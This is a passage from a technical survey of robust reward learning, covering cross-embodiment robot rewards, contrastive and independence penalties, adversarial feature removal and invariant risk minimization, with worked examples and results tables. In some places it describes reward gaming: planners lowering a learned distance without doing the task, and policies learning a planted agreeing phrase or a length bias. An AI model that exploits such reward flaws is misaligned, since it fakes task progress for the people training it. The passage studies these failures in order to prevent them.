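Comparing step $t$ of the robot's attempt with frame $t$ of the demonstration works only if both move at the same speed. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) aims to learn one reward for robots of very different shapes, which can take different amounts of time and use different strategies. The method needs videos of various bodies completing the same task, but nobody has to label which frames correspond.

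The loss, called temporal cycle-consistency, is related to InfoNCE but has no declared positives or negatives. The program takes frame $t$ of one video and computes a weighted average of the frames of another video, in which frames with similar embeddings get the most weight:

$$\tilde v=\sum_k\alpha_k v_k,\qquad \alpha_k\propto e^{-\lVert u_t-v_k\rVert^2}.$$

The program then goes back the same way, from $\tilde v$ to the first video, and computes the average frame number $\mu$ where it lands. The loss is $(\mu-t)^2$. If the program starts at frame 30 and returns to frame 34, the loss is 16. With a constant encoder, it always returns to the middle of the video, so the average loss for 100 frames is about 833. The program can return to the right frame only if the encoder represents something that changes during the task and appears in both videos.

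The main test was in a flat simulated world where an agent sweeps three objects into a zone. The agent had one of four bodies, either a gripper or a stick of one of three lengths, and each body had 1,000 demonstrations. The longest stick needed 48 steps on average and the gripper 111. Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on three bodies, then trained a policy for the fourth, using the distance to the average final frame as the reward. Whichever body was held out, policies learned faster with this reward than with one from a single-camera time-contrastive network or a classifier of final frames. The researchers also trained an encoder on real videos of people pushing an object, and a simulated robot arm learned the task faster with the resulting reward than with the simulator's own success signal.

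These results are good given that the nuisance feature was the robot's whole body, but the tests were fairly easy in other ways. In the sweeping task, the policy received exact object positions, so only the reward was computed from images. The researchers did not train a policy on a real robot. All the demonstrations were successful, a restriction that *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) tries to remove.

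Current reward models handle new robot bodies mainly through scale. *Robometer* was trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and its test set includes three bodies that were not in the training data. It starts from a vision-language model pretrained on general images and text. Replacing that model with an enlarged version of the smaller network from *ReWiND* reduced the correlation between Robometer's ranking of attempts and the true ranking from 0.64 to 0.01. Much of the transfer therefore seems to depend on pretraining.

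### The same task in human and robot videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, treated two videos as the same if they showed the same task, whoever performed it. Their method, DVD, is a discriminator $R$ that reads two videos and outputs the probability that they match. For two videos $d$ and $d'$ of one task and a video $d''$ of another, it minimizes

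$$-\log R(d,d')-\log\big(1-R(d,d'')\big).$$

The human videos came from a public collection of over 220,000 clips of people performing 174 simple actions with many different objects. The robot videos showed a few tasks in one setting. To use the reward, a person shows the robot a video of the task. A second network predicts what the camera would see after various sequences of actions, and the robot carries out the sequence whose predicted video best matches the person's video.

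Chen and colleagues tested on held-out simulated scenes that had new colours, then also a new viewpoint, and then also a new arrangement of objects. Training on human and robot videos raised success by about 20 percentage points on average over training on robot videos alone. They trained the prediction network afresh in each new scene, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well. They also tested on held-out tasks, and repeated both tests on a real robot arm with 20 trials each.

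| Training videos | New tasks, simulation | New scene, real arm | New scene and task, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Robot only | 33% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Robot and 2–3 human tasks | 42% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 44% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 55% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 46% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

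Human videos clearly help, but 20 trials are too few to say how many tasks are best. The held-out tasks were held out only from the training of the network that compares two encoded videos. DVD's video encoder had already trained on the whole collection of human videos, including the target actions.

DVD needs a task label for every video, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on coarse movements such as closing a door. Its negative examples are videos of other tasks, so it was not trained to reject partial or failed attempts at the right task, such as a robot reaching for the right drawer and missing the handle. *Robometer* and *RoboReward* add such attempts to their training data, while still pairing some recordings with the wrong task as DVD does. Both also take a written instruction instead of a demonstration video.

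### Learning progress without paired views

Another approach gets a distance to the goal from the order of frames alone. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an encoder called VIP on a large collection of everyday human videos. The program cuts out a random stretch of video and treats its last frame as the goal. If $d(o)$ is the distance from a frame to the goal and $o'$ is the next frame, training favours

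$$d(o)\approx1+\gamma\,d(o'),$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, so the distance roughly counts the frames that remain. The loss also pulls the first and last frames of the stretch together. Ma and colleagues show that this amounts to a contrastive loss in which the frames in between spread out in order, although no term pushes them apart directly.

The robot's reward at each step is the reduction in distance, $d(o)-d(o')$. Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the initial distance minus the final one, so moving back and forth earns no net reward. With a standard planner and no training on robot data, VIP solved about 30% of a set of simulated tasks, and about 45% when the planner could search longer. With other pretrained encoders, longer searches made the results worse, because the planner found ways to reduce the distance without doing the task.

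*LIV* (2023) extends the idea to goals described in words and tests it on human and robot videos not used in training.

VIP doesn't need labels for camera position or lighting, but its training doesn't teach it to ignore them either. The goal frame comes from the same video as the other frames and usually has the same lighting. The encoder is never trained to compare frames with a goal photograph taken in another room, so any robustness to such changes has to come from the variety of the videos.

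*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes VIP's objective as unbounded and hard to optimize reliably. Its model reads two frames, numbered $u$ and $v$, from a successful video of $T$ frames and predicts $(v-u)/(T-1)$. The target is negative when the frames are in reverse order, which gives the model examples of lost progress. On nine of ten simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations each, policies trained on this reward plus a success signal did better than those trained with VIP or the other learned rewards. Without the reversed pairs, success dropped sharply on two tasks where failed grasps are common.

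### Contrastive terms for language reward models

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) adds a contrastive term to preference training, for a total loss of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$. The researchers added it because the embeddings of preferred and rejected answers overlapped heavily, which suggested that the model was missing differences between them. One version of the term uses SimCSE, a method for sentence embeddings. The same text passes through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off each time. The two embeddings are the positive pair, and the other texts in the batch are the negatives. A second version, SwAV, groups embeddings into clusters and predicts the cluster of one embedding of a text from the other. The researchers applied each version either to single answers or to the difference between the two answers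 in a pair.

With the contrastive reward models, reinforcement learning was steadier, and GPT-4 rated the resulting answers slightly better. SimCSE on single answers did best overall.

This is a gain in sensitivity, and there is little reason to expect it to bring invariance to length or style, because the two members of a positive pair are the same text and never differ in either. A shorter answer with the same content would be a negative if it appeared in the batch. To teach the model to ignore length, a developer would have to use rewrites as positives, which brings back the problem that rewriting can change the content. The experiments didn't include a shift in which, for example, longer answers stop being better, and published tests of contrastive terms under such a shift are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026.

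### Negatives that show the same state

Developers often draw negatives at random, and some of these are false negatives, which match the anchor in everything that matters. In the drawer data, half of all randomly drawn images show the same drawer position as the anchor. Suppose an encoder responds only to the drawer, as the developer wants, and gives a similarity of 1 for the same position and −1 for the opposite one. If the anchor shows a closed drawer and both of its two negatives show open ones, the InfoNCE loss is almost zero. If one of the negatives also shows a closed drawer, the loss is 0.69. The encoder can then reduce the loss only by responding to nuisance features that the anchor shares with the positive but not with the false negative, such as the table in the background, so false negatives train it to do that.

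Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (*Debiased Contrastive Learning*, 2020) confirmed in an artificial setting that negatives with truly different labels give better embeddings. They also derived a corrected loss that doesn't need the labels, and it improved results on images, text and reinforcement learning. *I-Con* (2025) describes the correction as subtracting the false repulsion.

In video, a negative frame can show the same state as the anchor. The single-camera time-contrastive network draws negatives from as little as 0.4 seconds away, and a robot can hold still for that long. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) takes negatives at least 30 time steps from the anchor, which helps with pauses but not with movements that return to an earlier position.

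Two frames can look the same but belong to different stages of a task. *TimeRewarder* (Liu et al.) describes a hand that reaches for a drawer and later withdraws along the same path. If the two moments are four steps and one step from the goal, a model that sees only single images predicts the average, 2.5, for both. Giving it several recent frames would let it tell them apart.

### Shortcuts that solve the pairing

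An encoder can also satisfy a contrastive loss on correctly chosen pairs without representing the task. For example, a clock might hang on the wall behind the person pouring. Both cameras record the same clock time at any given moment and a different time at other moments, so an encoder that represents the clock can satisfy the time-contrastive loss and ignore the cup. Fading daylight would allow the same shortcut. Cycle-consistency has the same weakness if something unrelated to the task changes in the same way during every video.

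*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that if the underlying features are uniformly distributed, then for any one of them, there is an encoder that ignores it and another that distinguishes its values, and both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. In the paper's experiments, a lower loss sometimes went with worse recognition of certain features. A low contrastive loss on held-out videos is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has learned the task.

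In DVD's robot videos, the robot performed all the training tasks with the same furniture, so the scene is a less useful shortcut for telling the tasks apart.

### Smooth on successes, unreliable on failures

Most of these encoders train only on successes, which is their most serious problem for reinforcement learning because a policy in training mostly fails. In one *TimeRewarder* test, a robot arm made the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP's estimate of progress still rose because the motions resembled a real opening, and its embeddings did not clearly separate failed from successful attempts.

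*Robometer* measures the same weakness in a controlled experiment. One version learned only from the order of frames in successful recordings, although it doesn't use distances between embeddings. The table shows how closely the rewards followed time on successful attempts, how well the final rewards ranked attempts of different quality, and the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

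| Training signal | Follows time | Ranks attempts | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame order | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Frame order and comparisons between clips | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column barely changes, while the ability to rank attempts doubles. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for tests on failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries.

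Distances also have no fixed scale. A distance of 3 may mean that one task is nearly done and another has barely started. *Yuheng* (2026), a recent progress model, adds that distances become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot body changes. They are still used, however. *SRPO* (2025) rewards failed attempts by their distance to clusters of successful ones, which at least takes the reference points from many successes instead of a single goal photograph.

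Replacing distances with a large fine-tuned model doesn't solve the ranking problem by itself. *Robometer* took the general vision-language model on which its own model is based and fine-tuned it on a separate collection of robot failures and corrections. The resulting rewards followed time with a correlation of 0.73 but ranked attempts with a correlation of only 0.10. *Robometer*'s own model, without any training on that collection, scored 0.65 and 0.44.

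## Penalties that make the reward independent of a chosen feature

A penalty that grows when the reward and a nuisance feature vary together requires only a measurement of that feature for each answer, such as the answer's length or whether it opens with a compliment. A contrastive loss requires pairs of inputs, which someone has to write when the inputs are text.

### Counterfactual invariance and independence

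These penalties still aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's reward would be the same if the nuisance feature, $Z$, had been different. The data can't show this directly when $Z$ is length, because each answer has only one length. Wang and colleagues therefore train the reward to be statistically independent of $Z$, a consequence of invariance that they can measure. Short and long answers then have the same distribution of rewards.

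A counterfactually invariant reward depends only on the parts of an answer that $Z$ doesn't influence. This guarantees that the reward is independent of $Z$ only if those parts are also independent of $Z$ in the data. Wang and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which this condition holds. It fails if something else affects both $Z$ and those parts, for instance if $Z$ is length and people who know a subject write longer and more accurate answers.

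Independence also does not guarantee invariance. Suppose half the prompts are about cooking and half about maths, and half the answers to each are long. A reward model gives long cooking answers 1 and short ones −1, and does the opposite for maths. Long and short answers then each get 1 half the time and −1 half the time. The reward is independent of length, but changing any answer from long to short, or the reverse, moves its reward by two points.

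*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* gives conditions on the causal diagram under which a suitable conditional independence is enough to make a predictor counterfactually invariant. A developer has to know the diagram to use these conditions.

### When longer answers really are better

Suppose half the answers in a dataset are long, and 80% of the long answers are correct but only 40% of the short ones, because knowledgeable writers tend to write more. The reward should be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Padding doesn't make a wrong answer correct, so this reward is counterfactually invariant to length. But it averages 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so a training objective that penalizes dependence on length will penalize this reward.

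If the reward can depend only on correctness and length, the only reward fully independent of length is a constant, which is useless. Long answers would get one reward 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while short answers would have a 40/60 split. These two distributions match only if all the rewards are equal.

A real reward model can detect finer differences in quality, so it can satisfy the penalty by rewarding each answer according to its rank among answers of similar length. The median long answer, which is correct, then gets the same reward as the median short answer, which is wrong.

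In practice the penalty has a finite weight, and training settles somewhere between the right reward and the independent one.

### Comparing distributions of rewards

To measure how far two distributions differ, Wang and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It looks for the function whose average differs most between the two distributions, and takes the square of that difference:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\big)^2.$$

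The class $\mathcal F$ has to be limited, since otherwise the difference could grow without bound. The usual choice is the set of functions of size at most 1 in a space defined by a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two values are. The search then has a closed answer:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are second, independent draws. Take the kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. If short answers always get 0 and long ones always get 1, the MMD is 0.79. If short answers always get 0 and long ones get −1 or 1 with equal probability, the averages agree but the MMD is still 0.35. It can therefore detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss. The right reward in the example above has an MMD of 0.13.

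Wang and colleagues sort the answers into bins by $Z$ and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins:

$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. For length they tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. Thirty bins make 435 different pairs, and a training batch of 128 preferences has only about eight or nine answers per bin if the bins are equally full, so the estimates are noisy.

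The penalty was tested in two versions. The unconditional one compares the bins over all answers. The conditional one compares them separately within the chosen and the rejected answers, so it allows long answers to have higher rewards overall if labellers chose them more often.

Whether the conditional or unconditional penalty is better depends on why labels and length are correlated. Suppose that every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and that labellers pick the correct one. The right reward is then 1 for every chosen answer and 0 for every rejected one, regardless of length, so the conditional penalty is zero. The unconditional penalty still penalizes this reward if long answers are more often correct.

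Now suppose that correctness and length are unrelated, but labellers like both equally and toss a coin when two answers tie. Half of all answers are correct and half are long. Among the chosen answers, 80% of the short ones are correct, compared with 64% of the long ones, because a long answer can win without being correct. The right reward therefore violates the conditional penalty but satisfies the unconditional one. Wang and colleagues' diagram, in which the nuisance feature directly influences the labeller, describes this second case and so supports the unconditional version.

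### Flattery, length and discrimination

Wang and colleagues tested for flattery by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the data. Each prompt asked a question and said what the user thought the answer was, adding that the user wasn't sure. The phrase opened the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained reward models on these pairs, trained a policy on each reward, and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase, averaged over three runs.

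| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in every answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The conditional penalty suits the data better because answers with the phrase are correct 80% of the time and answers without it 20% of the time. A reward based only on correctness would therefore incur the unconditional penalty but not the conditional one.

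The test is narrower than the word "flattery" suggests. In the template, the user stated the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The results show that the penalty can reduce a policy's use of a stock phrase, but not whether it would stop a policy from agreeing with mistakes. The measure is also strict, because it counts a prompt only if all 50 of its answers contain the phrase.

The length experiment used ordinary preference data. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with different numbers of bins, penalty weights and restraints on the policy, and compared them with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward, many of them with an explicit deduction for length. At a given length, the policies trained with either version of the penalty generally won more comparisons against the starting model than the ordinary-reward policies did.

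Wang and colleagues also had the reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. Shorter answers ranked higher as the penalty weight increased. They interpret this as reduced bias, which is reasonable if the ordinary model overrated length. But the same trend would appear if the penalty were too strong and made the model favor short answers.

For discrimination, they kept the 35,567 preferences in a public dataset that mentioned words for age, gender or race, and sorted them into 60 bins. The word lists are a rough measure because they include "old" and "white", which don't always describe people. They then gave the trained policies yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The score is the size of the effect of age, gender and race on the decision, so zero is best.

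| Reward model | Attributes stated | Attributes implied by a name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |

This time the unconditional version did better. The effect of gender implied by a name was larger with the conditional version (0.264) than with the ordinary model (0.181). Neither penalty changed the quality of the policies' general answers much in GPT-4o's comparisons.

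### Less bias and less accuracy

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues turned collections of reviews into preference data. The prompt asked whether a review was positive or negative, and the correct label was the chosen answer. They filtered each collection so that all the positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as food for restaurants or music for films. A model could then learn that any review mentioning music is positive.

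The table shows the accuracy of the trained policies on reviews that mention the concept, followed by a bias score. A positive score means mentioning the concept pushes the policy toward "positive", a negative score means it pushes the policy toward "negative", and zero is best.

| Concept | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (restaurants) | 71.5%, bias 18.9 | 98.4%, bias 6.9 | 99.0%, bias 0.5 |
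| Music (films) | 74.0%, bias 13.5 | 88.4%, bias 9.5 | 55.7%, bias 2.9 |
| Acting (films) | 71.8%, bias −20.9 | 86.2%, bias −13.2 | 60.6%, bias −7.7 |
| Comedy (films) | 75.8%, bias 20.1 | 89.5%, bias 12.4 | 56.4%, bias 8.0 |
| Size (shoes) | 54.1%, bias −4.1 | 53.3%, bias −1.6 | 85.9%, bias −2.4 |

For restaurants, both penalties made the policy less biased and much more accurate. For films, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but sharply lowered the policy's accuracy, to 55.7%. A low bias score means little at that accuracy, because a policy that guessed at random would have no bias.

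The penalty weight for the conditional film model may have been too high. It was 0.3, three times the value for restaurants and shoes. But the unconditional film model had a weight of 3 and was the most accurate of the three, so a weight that suits one version is a poor guide to the right weight for the other. Across all these experiments, each version does better about half the time, and Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between them to future work.

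### Penalizing several features at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize several nuisance features together. Their method, PRISM, has two extra terms. For a pair of answers, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho_j^2.$$

The last sum is the decorrelation term, where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and feature $j$ over a batch of answers. Penalizing correlation is a weaker constraint than penalizing MMD, because correlation detects only linear relationships.

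The kernel term $K$ measures how alike the two answers are in their nuisance features:

$$K=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\phi_j(y_w)-\phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the measured value of feature $j$, $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. If the two answers match on every measured feature, such as length and tone, $K$ is 1, and the model has to separate their scores by an extra $\lambda_1$ to reach the same loss. If they differ greatly, $K$ is close to 0 and the pair has its ordinary effect. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which nuisance features can't explain the choice.

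Ye and colleagues keep both penalties small, with weights of at most 0.1. At that weight, a perfectly matched pair has a gradient at most about 11% larger than usual, and a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.025 to the loss. They also prove a bound on the learned reward's error, but the underlying theory concerns a kernel averaged over every possible change of length or tone, while the trained model uses measured scores.

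Two of these scores, the number of characters and the share of distinct words, come from simple rules. GPT-4o rates the others from 0 to 10, including flattery, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is a strange choice because GPT-4o is prompted to rate "how helpful and informative this response is", which is much of what a chatbot's reward model should measure, yet the decorrelation term reduces the reward's correlation with it. The weights are so small that the damage is probably limited, but a developer who raised them to get more invariance would be working against the reward model's purpose.

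RM-Bench tests reward models on chat, maths, code and safety, and is well suited to checking the result because it varies the style of the answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style as the worse answer in normal ones, and the less elaborate style in hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three. The table compares PRISM with two other reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, as of October 2025.

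| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |

(PRISM's three levels average 71.3%, and its four subjects average 73.1%. These averages should be identical, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong.)

PRISM has the highest average by a small margin, but on the hard comparisons it scores below chance and six points below URM. Its score falls by 44 points from easy to hard, compared with 42 for Skywork-Reward and 31 for URM, so by this measure PRISM depends on style more than the other two. On RewardBench it averaged 87.8%, and the best of the other methods compared averaged 87.0%.

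Ye and colleagues nevertheless found near-zero correlations between PRISM's rewards and length, tone and flattery on the same RM-Bench answers. The rewards of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same base correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and flattery.

Both findings can be true. One reason is that formatting isn't among the penalized features. Another is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas a ranking test compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, with rewards of 0.25 and 1.25, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, with rewards of −0.25 and 0.75. The correlation between reward and length is zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt doesn't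 change it. Training can therefore satisfy the decorrelation term by lowering the rewards for prompts that call for long answers, without reducing the preference for length within each prompt. Wang and colleagues' bins also mix prompts, so their penalty has a similar weakness.

### Training against a second network

Instead of measuring dependence with a formula, a developer can train a second network to find it. This network, the adversary, receives the encoder's features and tries to recover $Z$ from them. The encoder trains to help the reward and to hinder the adversary:

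$$\min_{\text{encoder, reward}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversary}}.$$

The usual way to do both at once is gradient reversal. The adversary trains as usual, but the gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns features that increase the adversary's errors. If $Z$ has two equally common values and the best possible adversary can't get its loss below 0.69, the features carry no information about $Z$. Any reward computed from them is then independent of $Z$ and, as before, loses true signal if $Z$ correlates with quality.

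Stadie and colleagues used gradient reversal in 2017 to remove the camera's viewpoint from an imitation reward. Żołna and colleagues tried this approach on their simulated robot arms and found that it didn't adequately prevent spurious correlations. Their own method, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), needs no second network. It is the constrained classifier that, combined with altered images, worked despite irrelevant blocks on the table.

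Imitation rewards especially need such a constraint. Early in training, the expert's frames differ from the policy's because the expert is doing the task. As the policy improves, that difference shrinks, and a classifier trained to tell the two apart relies more and more on nuisance features, which makes the reward worse.

TRAIL takes the first ten frames of each episode, from the expert ($\hat s_E$) and from the policy ($\hat s_A$). Little or no task behaviour appears in them, so only nuisance features can separate them. If $G$ is the classifier's ordinary objective, TRAIL maximizes

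$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf 1\big[\text{accuracy on early frames}\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

Training reverses the classifier's objective on the early frames whenever the classifier identifies at least half of them correctly. The reversal stops when accuracy falls below one half, because otherwise the classifier could learn to get every early frame wrong, which would require the same nuisance features as getting them right.

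This method requires a set of frames that differ only in nuisance features, but not a list of those features. Recordings of random movements in the expert's and the policy's settings worked about as well as early frames. Performance hardly changed with between 1 and 20 early frames and slowly declined with more, presumably because later frames begin to show the task. The constraint would miss a nuisance feature that appears only late in an episode, such as a shadow that falls across the table halfway through.

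A further test confirmed that the ordinary classifier had relied on the starting positions of the irrelevant blocks. Żołna and colleagues started the policy's training episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer distinguished the expert from the policy, and the ordinary classifier then did much better. TRAIL also solved the lifting task when the expert's gripper had a different colour, and its policy outscored the human demonstrators. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same reversed objective to early frames of stored recordings, so a reward model can train without a robot collecting new attempts.

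### Splitting the representation of a text

The main recent example of adversarial training for text is CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It compresses the language model's representation of an answer into two vectors. The first has 128 numbers and is meant for task features, and the reward depends on it alone. The second has 512 and is meant for everything else. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original representation from both vectors, so that neither ends up carrying no information, and two further penalties limit how much information each one carries.

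The adversary is trained to predict from the second list which answer the labeller preferred, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to remove whatever helps that prediction. This does not check for length in the features that determine the reward, and in principle it could work against the aim. If longer answers win more often, length in the second list lowers the adversary's loss, so the encoder is trained to remove it. The decoder still needs length and has to get it from the first list, which determines the reward.

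The experimental results were better than this argument suggests. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:", the phrase that Liu and colleagues used, to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of conversations. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The researchers specified which feature to ignore for two of the competing methods: ODIN, which gives that feature a separate output, and a penalty based on MMD. The table shows ranking accuracy on the altered test data.

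| Reward model | Told the feature | Training source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | Yes | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| One compressed list | No | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The fourth row is CausalRM without the split, the decoder or the adversary. Limiting the information that reaches the reward was enough to match the methods that were given the feature, and it accounts for about two thirds of CausalRM's gain on the training source. On that source, removing only the adversary lowered the score by 3.3 points, while removing both limits on information lowered it by 24.6.

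For length, the split and the adversary mattered more. The researchers grouped correct solutions to maths problems by length and measured how much the average reward varied between the groups. It should hardly vary, since all the solutions were correct. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 with the MMD penalty, 0.12 for ODIN, 0.13 for CausalRM without its adversary and 0.14 with a single compressed list. The ordinary model scored shorter solutions markedly higher on this task, whereas in conversation the usual bias is towards longer answers.

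CausalRM still responded to the final answer of a maths solution, which is the feature that should matter. Its reward changed more than the other models' when the researchers altered that answer. It also ranked unaltered data more accurately than the ordinary model. On maths, its accuracy was 70.1% for the training sources and 85.6% for other sources, against 67.9% and 83.0% for the ordinary model. On conversations, it was 72.3% and 62.3%, against 70.6% and 59.7%.

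## Invariant risk minimization and reward learning from several demonstrators

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to ignore features whose relationship to the label differs between environments. In the drawer data, the lamp is such a feature. It agrees with the success label 90% of the time in laboratory A and 80% in B, while the drawer agrees with the label 75% of the time in both.

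### One predictor for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a predictor $w$, which turns the features into an output. If $R^e$ is the average loss (the risk) in environment $e$, the IRM problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

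The constraint requires that refitting $w$ to the data from one environment alone not improve the model there. With squared error or cross-entropy, the best predictor is the average label given the features, so this average has to be the same in every environment. A representation that contains only the drawer's position meets this condition, since a closed drawer is labeled a success 75% of the time in both A and B. If the representation also includes the lamp, the average differs between the two environments.

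This condition is usefully looser than the independence penalties. If staff in A photographed more closed drawers than staff in B, a reward that depends only on the drawer would be higher on average in A, and an independence penalty would count that difference against it. IRM compares only what a closed drawer indicates in A and in B, so it does not penalize the difference.

Solving the problem exactly is impractical, because every change to $\Phi$ would require finding the best $w$ again in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplify it. Doubling the features and halving the predictor leaves the model unchanged, so they fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ produce the output itself. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the slope of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero there. Their practical version, IRMv1, penalizes the square of this slope:

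$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is pooled training. The penalty tests only whether rescaling the output would help in some environment, which is weaker than the original constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that some predictors could pass this test without being invariant, and they left open whether the rest of the objective would always exclude them.

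### The penalty on the drawer and the lamp

The drawer example is small enough to work out by hand. Let $y$ be 1 for a success label and −1 for a failure label, let $x_1$ be 1 for a closed drawer and −1 for an open one, and let $x_2$ be 1 for warm light and −1 for cold. For a reward $f$ trained with squared error, the risk is $\mathbb E[(y-f)^2]$ and its slope at $w=1$ is

$$2\big(\mathbb E[f^2]-\mathbb E[fy]\big).$$

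The average of $x_1y$ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in every laboratory, so the best multiplier for the drawer is 0.5 everywhere. The average of $x_2y$ is 0.8 in A, 0.6 in B and −0.8 in C. The best multiplier for the lamp therefore differs between A and B, and 0.7 is halfway between their two values.

| | $f=0.5\,x_1$ (drawer) | $f=0.7\,x_2$ (lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in A | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Risk in B | 0.75 | 0.65 |
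| Slope in A | 0 | −0.14 |
| Slope in B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Penalty in each | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Risk in C | 0.75 | 2.61 |

Summed over the two training laboratories, the risk is 1.50 for the drawer and 1.02 for the lamp. The lamp's total penalty is $0.0392\lambda$, so with these multipliers and no data from C, IRMv1 selects the drawer once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12.

A trained model can also mix the two features, which requires a larger $\lambda$. The pooled predictor gives the drawer a weight of 0.29 and the lamp 0.60. Its average risk in A and B is 0.44 and its penalty is 0.0072 in each, so using the drawer alone gives a lower IRMv1 objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 44. When IRMv1 is minimized over all mixtures, the lamp still has a weight of 0.27 at $\lambda=100$, against 0.53 for the drawer. The sign of this reward follows the drawer, but its risk in C is 1.14, worse than the risk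 of 1 for a reward that is always zero. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ the lamp's weight falls to about 0.05.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on the coloured digits that the drawer example is based on. Their network reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% when the colours were reversed, while pooled training reached 17.1% on the reversed colours. However, as Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 using accuracies that included the test environment, which gave IRMv1 an advantage over pooled training.

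### Demonstrators as environments

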